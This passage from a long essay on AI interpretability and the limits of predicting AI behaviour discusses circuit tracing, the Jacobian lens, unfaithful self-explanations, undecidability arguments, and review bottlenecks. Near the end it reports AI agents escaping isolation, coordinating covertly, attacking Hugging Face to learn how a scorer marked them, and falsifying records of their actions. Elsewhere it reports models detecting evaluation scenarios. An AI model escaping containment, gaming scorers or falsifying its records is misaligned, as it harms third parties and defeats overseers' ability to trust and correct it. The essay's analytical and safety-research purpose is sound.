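Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. The graph shows several calculations running in parallel. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's final digit, 5. Others estimate the sum, with varying precision, at around 92. These results combine only at the end to give 95, the one number near 92 that ends in 5. A person would normally add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add the tens.

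The interventions mostly fit this picture. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model kept its estimate of the size but got the last digit wrong. It answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. When they suppressed the final 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such coincidences. The experiment seems to confirm that the model computes the last digit and the size by separate routes, but not every detail of those routes.

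The model does not describe this procedure when it talks about its arithmetic. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues for the point that a language model's verbal report of how it adds has little to do with how it got the result. A report that the program added the units and carried the one would give a valid way of getting 95, which a user could follow to check the answer, but it would be a false explanation of why this program produced 95 on this occasion.

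The mismatch is fairly easy to explain. Much of the text a language model learns from explains addition the way schools teach it, so the model is likely to give that explanation when asked. Training also rewarded correct sums but didn't require the explanation to match the method. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own behaviour, though we usually can't check those accounts by looking inside their brains.

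### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this informally and chose the prompts themselves, so the share might differ for the questions users ask. They also say that the cases they describe are selected successes, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

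The substitute is quite a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest version for a small 18-layer model on text where the model predicted the next word correctly but with little confidence. Without the corrections for individual texts, the substitute's top choice matched the model's half the time. The corrections make the match exact but don't explain why the two differed. They appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which influence other features but have no traceable causes. In one case, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. The part of the graph that dealt with the scrambled words was almost entirely error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

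Copying the attention patterns leaves another large gap in the explanation. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature for the correct option was active at B. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on which words the model connected with which, and the method takes those connections as given.

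The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. The researchers found features in Claude that promote declining to answer, and familiar names suppress these. When the model makes up facts about somebody, this may be partly because these features were inactive when they should have been active. It is hard to identify which inactive features matter because there are tens of millions of them.

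People also make mistakes when they label features. In ordinary text, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 looks much like a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues confused the two at first, and noticed only because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when the feature was active. Nobody can list every request that a model should refuse, so labels for features connected with refusal, which matter much more than labels for arithmetic, are probably less reliable.

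### Concepts ready to be put into words

More recent work reads a language model's internal states without building a substitute. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a tool called the *Jacobian lens* to look for internal states that a model is ready to express in words, whether or not it does.

At each layer, a language model passes on a long list of numbers, h. A small change to h at one layer leads to a change in the list at the final layer, from which the program reads off its next word. Calculus gives the size of this effect for any one text. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand texts and over later positions in each text:

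J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

They then multiply the current list by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones this internal state would tend to make the model write, now or later, in an average context. The averaging matters because the same state might lead to an unusual word in one particular text for reasons unrelated to what it generally represents.

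When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

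Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8", in which case the exchange would just swap one answer for another. They exchanged the answers directly and found that the intermediate concepts had to be exchanged earlier than the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, to have an effect. This suggests that the model arrives at "spider" before "8". They saw a similar order in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readings one after another.

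A single direction can also serve many purposes. In prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the researchers swapped the direction for France with the one for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The method often fails, but success on several different questions is unlikely to be luck.

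These readable states are a small part of what goes on in the model. They account for less than 10% of the variation in its internal activity at any layer, and a good deal of what the model does seems not to depend on them at all. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving the model the same passage with different tasks:

| Task | Can the lens read the relevant fact? | What happens when researchers exchange it? |
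|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Yes, "Spanish" | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes, "Spanish" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes, "Spanish" | The model carries on in Spanish |
| Say how many characters a line has | Yes, a number in the forties | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Continue a text with lines of the same length | No | The lines break where they did before |

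In the third row, an observer sees the model writing Spanish and finds "Spanish" inside it, but the exchange shows that the second fact doesn't explain the first. The model must keep whatever makes it go on writing in Spanish somewhere else, in a form that the lens can't read. A readable state is therefore only a possible explanation of behaviour, and only an intervention can show whether the behaviour depends on it.

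The lens has other limits. It can name only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction in text that a model reads) appears as two words. It gives a list of words without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might be parts of one thought or of three. Some readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict which tasks will use the readable states.

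Almost all of this evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, the company that makes it, but outsiders can try the methods on other models. In 2025 Anthropic released software for tracing models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). In an invited comment on the 2026 work, Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on such a model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example. These replications make it unlikely that the lens works only on Claude, but most of the detailed results still rest on Anthropic's own experiments.

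### Can the model explain itself?

Asking a model for its reasons would be much easier than tracing them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often read it. The addition example shows that an explanation given afterwards can be wrong, but reasoning written beforehand might be more reliable, because the model can use it to work out the answer.

There is some evidence that it does. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active readable concepts at each point in the text, over a range of layers. The model did much worse on questions with a hidden intermediate step, and with the strongest suppression it got almost none of them right. Its performance on school mathematics problems also fell when it had to answer at once, but fell much less when it could write out its working. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps do some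 of the work the model would otherwise have to do internally. If so, the written working is at least partly a cause of the answer.

A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer and still leave out something important. A researcher can test for this without looking inside the network. She asks a set of multiple-choice questions, asks them again with a note suggesting a particular answer, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the note when it changes the answer. Suppose she asks 200 questions, and the model switches to the suggested answer in 60 of them when the note is added. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so she also repeats the questions without the note and finds that about 10 answers switch to that option anyway. If the reasoning mentions the note in 20 of the 60 cases, it doesn't mention it in the other 40. Chance can account for about 10 of those, which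 leaves about 30 answers that depended on the note without the reasoning saying so.

A test like this can reveal gaps in an explanation but can hardly show that it is complete, because the researcher only finds omissions she has planted. With the lens, researchers can sometimes find omissions that nobody planted. Gurnee and colleagues gave models artificial scenarios designed to test their conduct, and found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the internal states even though the output contained nothing similar. When they suppressed these concepts, the models sometimes behaved worse. Someone reading only the output would have attributed the good behaviour to the reasons the model gave, and missed that it partly depended on the model recognising a test.

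Models' reports about themselves are sometimes accurate, however. In another experiment, the researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the model's internal state while it processed a question about whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model then usually named the right word, and only at the point where its answer called for one. This shows that an internal state can cause an accurate report. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had already written the beginning of the answer, in which the model claimed to have detected something, so the model only had to name the word.

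A model's own explanation is evidence of why it acted, though not very strong evidence. It seems most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without writing down the steps, since an observer can alter a step and see whether the conclusion changes. It is least trustworthy for quick, practised tasks like adding two small numbers, where the model doesn't need the steps it describes.

### How much further can this go?

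Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time. Early microscopes were poor, and biologists learned a great deal by improving them. On this view, it is too soon to be discouraged by a success rate of a quarter. In a few years, researchers have gone from studying a network that can only do clock arithmetic to studying commercial language models. The gaps in circuit tracing are fairly specific, so researchers can work on them, and attention is the obvious one to work on first.

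Better instruments may not make a network's inner working easy to understand. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one method in a tiny network, and doubted that their approach would scale without automation. Circuit tracing draws the graph automatically, but people still do most of the labelling and grouping. The parts also do not seem to get simpler as the tool gets more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no single feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the researchers used more of them. A more faithful description may therefore also be longer, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

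Engineers could instead train a network to be readable, for example by forcing most of its weights to be zero. If every unit takes input from 1,000 others, a billion paths lead back three layers from any one unit. Cutting the inputs to ten per unit leaves 1,000 paths, which a patient person could check. But like Erden's modular system, the network would still have to store all its knowledge. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, and a layer whose units have ten inputs each needs 100,000 units to have as many. The engineer would have far fewer paths to follow but a hundred times as many units to label. That could well be a good trade for explaining one decision, though not for understanding the whole network.

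Much of the disagreement about interpretability arises because people want different things from it. The loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision. If an engineer can find the features that counted against her, replace them and see the decision change, the applicant has most of what she asked for, even if the rest of the network is still obscure. Present methods can sometimes provide this, and it is reasonable to expect them to do so more often.

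The person deciding whether to put a machine in charge of a hospital pharmacy needs to know that it has no hidden dangerous habits, and a collection of well-explained successes can't establish that. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag suspicious records for review, but they do not claim that it is sufficient to monitor a model. The practised operations in their experiments ran without using the readable states, and a bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might do the same, so the lens could miss it. If the lens shows the word "trick" as the machine fills a prescription, she has a good reason to stop it, but she learns little from the absence of such a word.

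## What the proofs of unpredictability show

Several writers on AI safety think mathematics has already ruled out proving that a machine has no dangerous habits. Such a proof would matter if nobody could establish this by looking inside the machine. Some writers cite theorems about computation, while others argue directly that nobody can foresee what a more intelligent being will do. These arguments rest on quite different assumptions, and people often apply them to kinds of prediction they don't cover.

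### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, such as returning the square of any number they receive, rather than properties of their text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no procedure can finish and correctly answer, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

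*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version of the reasoning. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program was safe. A hostile programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, acts unsafely if the verdict is "safe", and acts safely if the verdict is "unsafe". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

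The theorem no longer applies if the checker may sometimes answer "don't know". A hospital could install only the programs that pass and turn away the rest, including some that are perfectly safe. Nor does the theorem prevent anyone from proving things about one particular program. Suppose a learning system recommends doses of a drug, and a programmer adds a last line:

dose = min(recommendation, 40)

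This program never gives out more than 40 milligrams, because the dose it gives is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 40. The proof requires no knowledge of what the system has learned. No procedure can test every program for this limit, because it is a non-trivial property of behaviour, but no such procedure is needed to be sure about this program.

Melo and colleagues propose a general version of this safeguard. A second program, the *judge*, inspects every output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless one. This works only if the system always produces an output to inspect. An ordinary neural network does, since it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers limit the length. If they run the model in a loop to make an agent, they must limit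 the loop too. The judge also has to consider the whole series of outputs, since it would otherwise approve five separate doses of 40 milligrams in one afternoon. Melo and colleagues think the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. A rule such as "do the patient no harm" is much harder to specify than a limit of 40 milligrams.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved, including some about particular programs. A machine could therefore be safe even if its safety cannot be proved in the system its builders use. This limit is real, but it gives no reason to think that a program written with a proof in mind would be one of the unprovable cases.

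### Machines with finite memory

Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on their memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, then within 2^M steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and start repeating itself. Watching it for that many steps is therefore enough to learn everything it will ever do.

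With ten bits of memory, that takes at most 1,024 steps. With a million bits, which is very little for a modern computer, the maximum is a number with about 301,000 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers should aim for systems whose behaviour can be checked in about 2⁸⁰ steps. A single machine running a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to do that.

Melo and colleagues also say that checking a computer requires a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by an even bigger one. The obstacle seems to be time rather than the checker's size, since a checker can run a copy of the computer and count its steps using little more than twice the memory.

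Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can in principle settle whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that a general AI that rewrites itself won't stay fixed. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can certify every statement that holds in all finite structures. He concludes that a safety certificate is sure to last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

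This conclusion seems too strong. The dosing program may change its recommendations every day for years, and the limit will hold as long as nothing can alter the last line. Protecting this line does restrict how the system can change, and Gumbau Mezquita would probably raise this objection, since he regards all such safeguards as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. But the system can still learn a great deal about medicine.

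Rice's theorem concerns what a program will do for every possible input, or over an unlimited time. We can still find out what any program will do in its next million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. The theorem therefore bears on whether the pharmacy's machine could ever give a dangerous dose, not on which dose it will give the next patient.

### Processes without a shortcut

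Running a program is of little use as a forecast if it takes as long as waiting for the outcome. Astronomers can often predict faster, because a formula gives the position of an idealised planet at any date without going through the dates in between. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that many systems, which he called *computationally irreducible*, allow no such shortcut. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps requires following all million steps or doing a calculation of similar length.

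Wolfram starts from the fact that some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers. Anyone who wants to predict such a system also has to use a computer, and no computer can systematically get ahead of another that is equally powerful. He treats irreducibility as established for such systems. His thesis was that it is common in nature, and the evidence for this was largely that nobody had found shortcuts.

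He has since applied the idea to minds and to AI. An excerpt on the Wolfram Science website suggests that each step in a train of human thought follows definite rules, although the result seems to follow no obvious laws. In *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he says that AI will always have some unexpected consequence, and that no list of principles will constrain it as we want.

However, a forecaster may not need a shortcut. If she has a copy of the system and a computer ten times as fast, she can run all the same steps and finish early. She may also not need to know every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this idea in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, using *cellular automata*, a standard example of simple rules that produce complicated results.

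The simplest of these is a row of cells, each of them black (1) or white (0). At every step, all the cells change at once, and the new colour of each depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Under the rule that Wolfram numbered 146, a cell will be black at the next step in two cases:

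- It and both its neighbours are black.
- It is white and exactly one neighbour is black.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and it may be irreducible, though nobody has proved this. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into groups of three and recorded only whether all three were black. The following short row, with white cells on both sides, shows what happens to this coarser record:

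| Step | Cells, in groups of three | All three black? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010 111 111 111 001 | no, yes, yes, yes, no |
| 1 | 100 011 111 110 110 | |
| 2 | 010 101 111 100 000 | |
| 3 | 000 000 111 010 000 | no, no, yes, no, no |

The coarse record follows a much simpler rule, number 128. A group is all black three steps later only if it and both neighbouring groups are all black now.

The reason is that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. Call the five cells a, b, c, d and e, and suppose b, c and d are black after a step. If c was black before, then b and d must have been black too, or c would have turned white. Since b and d also stayed black, a and e must have been black as well. If c was white before, then exactly one of b and d was black. But that cell would have turned white because its neighbour c was white, and we supposed that b and d are both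 black after the step. Each step back therefore adds a black cell at each end, so the three cells come from nine black cells three steps earlier, which is exactly three groups.

A row of 1,001 all-black groups therefore loses one group from each end every three steps, and has none left after 1,503 steps. Anyone can work this out without running the automaton. Meanwhile, the cells around the row may behave in very complicated ways, and changing a few of them at the start can have effects that spread without limit, but these effects never show up in the coarse record.

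Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules, but the coarser version of a rule may be as complicated as the original. They failed with rule 30 and 15 others, and suspect that they lacked the computing power. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only rule they knew to be irreducible. Its coarse description is predictable only in a trivial way. It records whether each group of five cells reads 01010, a sequence that can be present at the start but never arises afterwards, so every later entry is "no".

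Irreducibility doesn't rule out useful forecasts, but a forecast is useful only if the coarse description answers a question somebody cares about. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld also study a rule in which black cells behave like cars on a one-lane road, each moving forward if the space ahead is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells is enough to distinguish empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which is most of what a driver wants to know. But a description that leaves out single cases won't help a patient who wants to know about her own prescription.

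Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems have predictable aspects. *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI*, on the blog New Savanna (2024), quotes an essay in which he says that these systems always contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and that science usually concentrates on these pockets. As with the logistic map, knowing rule 146 completely doesn't let anyone foresee every detail, but reasoning from the rule made it possible to prove something about its large-scale behaviour.

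### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that applies specifically to intelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. His argument is short enough to set out in full:

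1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
4. So she would be as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

In chess, being able to predict a player's moves seems to be enough to match its play. In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could have played at least as well by making those moves herself. Whether she would also be as smart as the program depends on how she knew the moves.

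A person could predict a chess program's every move by running a copy of it. She could win games with those moves, but all the chess skill would be in the copy. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes a similar claim about chess programs but avoids this problem by saying that programmers give up their ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof needs the same restriction, and would then no longer cover developers who can run an exact copy of their own system.

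She might also have more time. A reader points out in a comment on the Arbital page that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. If a program examined a million positions before each move, and she needed a minute for each, finding its next move would take her about two years. If the program waited for her, she would have predicted its decision without being as smart in any ordinary sense, since most people count speed as part of being smart. If it didn't wait, she would find the right move only after the program had made it.

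A forecaster might predict only some of a program's decisions. When a chess program has one legal move, a beginner can predict it, and a good player can foresee many obvious recaptures. Predicting these moves doesn't make someone a champion, because the program's superiority lies in its other moves. The proof therefore rules out only a forecaster who is right about every decision, and she could be right about 95% of them without contradicting it. The proof doesn't show whether the remaining 5% include the decisions that matter.

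The remaining claim is roughly that an unaided person with no extra time can't foresee all the decisions of a system that makes better decisions than she does. This is probably true, but it is close to a definition of "better".

Yampolskiy concedes that his result doesn't rule out "better-than-random statistical analysis". He also says, citing Israeli and Goldenfeld, that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. Yet he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from the proof. Even if nobody can predict which dose a brilliant pharmacist program will choose, a last line that caps the dose at 40 milligrams will keep it within that limit. People may fairly doubt that anyone could state and enforce enough such limits, but the difficulty of predicting single decisions doesn't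 show that they couldn't. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify and fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, though he is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

The proof also doesn't explain why NARS is hard to predict. NARS is much less intelligent than its users, and its answers can still surprise them.

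### Knowing who will win

The idea that nobody can foresee the choices of a superior mind owes much to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He recalled attempting something like a story about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. Arbital gives the name *Vinge's Principle* to the narrower claim that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any field too complicated for perfect play. The claim is limited to such fields because in a very simple game everybody may already know the best moves.

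The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more interested in what people can still predict. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't guess either player's next move any better than the other's, but he is confident Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't say which way a friend will turn at each junction on the way to the airport, but she can be fairly sure they will get there.

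An observer can expect Deep Blue to win without being able to predict the moves that lead to the win. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities that the observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. Suppose, for illustration, that at each of 40 turns the observer narrows Deep Blue's choice to three moves. She knows one of them is a blunder but can't tell which, so she gives each a probability of one third. RandomBlue will blunder on about a third of its turns, and its chance of getting through the game without a blunder is (2/3)⁴⁰, or about one in eleven million. Deep Blue identifies the blunder and avoids it every time. The observer gives the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

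Her confidence in Deep Blue depends on knowing what it is trying to achieve and that it is good enough to achieve it against this opponent. In the airport case, the friend must also know the city and the car must not break down. Competence is usually easier to establish than the goal, because a player's past results are good evidence of its skill.

A system doesn't need much intelligence for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. Its owner can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many guests she has. The thermostat is predictable in the same way as Kasparov, because what it does at each moment depends on how far the room is from the target.

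This kind of prediction works much less well when the goal is uncertain, because a driver's greater competence makes the outcome the visitor wants more likely only to the extent that he wants it too. Suppose she is only 60% sure that her friend is driving to the airport, and otherwise expects him to stop at his sister's and make her miss the flight. If he reaches his destination 90% of the time, she has a 54% chance of catching her plane and a 36% chance of ending up at the sister's house. If he always reaches it, those chances rise to 60% and 40%.

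The rules of chess define its goal, and Deep Blue's programmers built that goal into the program. Few other tasks have a goal as clear. In NARS, derived goals can outlast the goals that users gave the system. The developers of a language model choose what training rewards, but they can't tell from that exactly what the trained model will pursue. A long record of success is weaker evidence of a system's goal than one might hope, because two different goals may lead to the same behaviour until a situation arises in which they conflict.

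An observer can still predict a few things without knowing the goal. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we could recognise an alien machine as a good design if we saw it transmitting energy efficiently, whatever the energy was for. Knowing a system's physical limits can also help. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. That confidence comes from knowing what the program is connected to, and would be misplaced if the program had a robot arm.

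### Actions, properties and principles

The four arguments restrict different kinds of forecast, and each takes for granted some knowledge of the system:

| Argument | Single actions | General properties | What the forecaster already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | No limit over a fixed number of steps | No one method works for all programs, but proofs about particular ones are possible | The whole program |
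| Computational irreducibility | No quicker way than taking the steps | Sometimes predictable in a coarser description | The exact rule |
| Yampolskiy's proof | An unaided person can't foresee all of them | Statistical forecasts are possible | The final goals |
| Vinge's Principle | Exact moves are unpredictable in complicated fields | The result is predictable if the goal and competence are known | Often the criterion for choosing moves |

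None of these arguments shows that people can't understand a system's principles. Most of them apply even to someone who has the program, so they support Wang's view that a person can understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. But a person can also have the whole program, weights included, without understanding it, so the arguments don't show that anyone will have the understanding Wang promises.

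The proofs also give little support to Wang's explanation of unpredictability. He attributes it to a machine's history and its shortage of time and memory, but rule 110 is irreducible even though it learns nothing and never runs short of time. Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that have no experience. No general theorem about computation can settle whether, or by how much, experience and limited resources make a learning system's actions harder to predict, because that depends on how such systems work.

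## How speed, memory and different experience make actions hard to anticipate

Wang's fourth premise is that speed, memory and unfamiliar experience make a machine's individual actions hard to foresee. Evidence for this has to come from actual machines. The three causes need separate tests because someone who can't keep up with a machine may still understand it once it stops, but slowing it down won't help someone who lacks the right concepts. Wang mostly discusses the machine's limited time and memory, though the people watching it often have less of both.

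### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that people may be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but worried that they might do so too late. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he has reacted to seeing it. The same thing can happen over months. The owner of a bottle factory running at maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

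An off switch doesn't solve this, because the operator can stop the machine but lacks the information to decide when. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have good muscles but can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are. Steadying the logistic map also depended on knowing its current value accurately.

Wiener's main example was the checkers programs of the time. They chose moves by weighing factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and they adjusted the weights using records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the person who programmed them.

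Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He had written a checkers program that IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes as apparently the world's first self-learning program. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, only what people have put into it comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

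Samuel was right that the program's play came from its rules, but this doesn't answer Wiener. A person can write a set of rules without seeing everything that follows from them, as Turing had pointed out ten years before. The phrase "put in" is also too broad, because Samuel put in the method for adjusting the weights, but the weights came from games. And a subsidiary intention can still do harm even if the program derives it by following its programmers' rules exactly, as NARS did when it derived the goal of selling a car from the goal of being rich.

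Samuel did not change his mind, and in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid (Samuel, 1981). Yet he also said that computers were a million times faster than the brain. If we take that literally, a machine does in one second what would take a brain eleven and a half days. If an operator needs a minute to decide whether to intervene, the machine can do what would take a brain nearly two years in that time.

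None of this makes the machine incomprehensible in principle. If it keeps a record, people can go through its actions afterwards as slowly as they like, which is why Creel doesn't count speed as a source of opacity. But they need enough time to catch up. A program that works for a minute and then waits for a day gives them plenty. If a program writes ten pages an hour without a break and its only reader manages four, she falls six pages further behind every hour. After 1,000 hours she has 6,000 unread pages, which would take her another 1,500 hours to read.

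### Code that nobody has time to read

Some software companies are already in this position. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer made to its programs. The engineers roughly met the goal in ten months, by which time the company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI.

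Normally a colleague reads a change before it goes into the program. But the number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and the number of people reviewing them to only 1.5 times. The following table combines this growth with the percentages that He and colleagues report, so the later numbers are approximate:

| For every 100 changes at the start | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
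| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed still grew about ninefold. Much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so careful review grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers.

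The obstacle here is the amount of code. Reviewers could have read any single change, and doubling the number of reviewers would have returned each one's workload to its old level. It is unclear how much harm the shortage of reviewers did. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it was keen on AI and didn't limit what engineers could spend on it. Even so, an engineer who hasn't read a change will struggle to anticipate its effects, even if the change is sound.

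### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another. Within hours of the first message on their main message board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. In about five days, the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

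Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI finding out what had happened. They had 1.2 million entries copied from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and written reasoning of one agent. Their reconstruction involved several kinds of work:

1. They sorted the entries, most of which were fragments of files, into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.
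2. The transcripts gave no times for single actions, so they worked out a way to estimate them and tested it on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times.
3. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.
4. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. From this they judged that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

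Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words. If the average was a million words, one person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 43 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's language models. Under OpenAI's final usage limit, the copies could in theory have processed that much text in about five minutes.

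The investigators found a good explanation, which METR published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would mark them, rather than to steal the answers. The explanation didn't cover how training had produced such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including that question, could take weeks or months. The incident therefore fits both Wiener's warning and his concession that understanding may come eventually.

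People can work out afterwards what a fast machine did only if its record is true. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These cases were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. If an agent successfully erased the evidence of its actions, people might never be able to reconstruct them, even though the agent's design would be no harder to understand than before.

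### What a system remembers

A language model can draw on facts from three places. Suppose someone uses one to plan a dinner. The model's weights supply the fact that satay sauce contains peanuts. The conversation so far contains the fact that one guest is allergic to them. A note that the program saved last month, and gives the model at the start of every new conversation, contains the fact that the user has no oven.

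| Where the fact is | When it changes | Whether people can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | When developers train the model | Only partly, with interpretability tools |
| The text the model has in front of it, called its *context* | With every message and every result of an action | Yes, though it may be very long |
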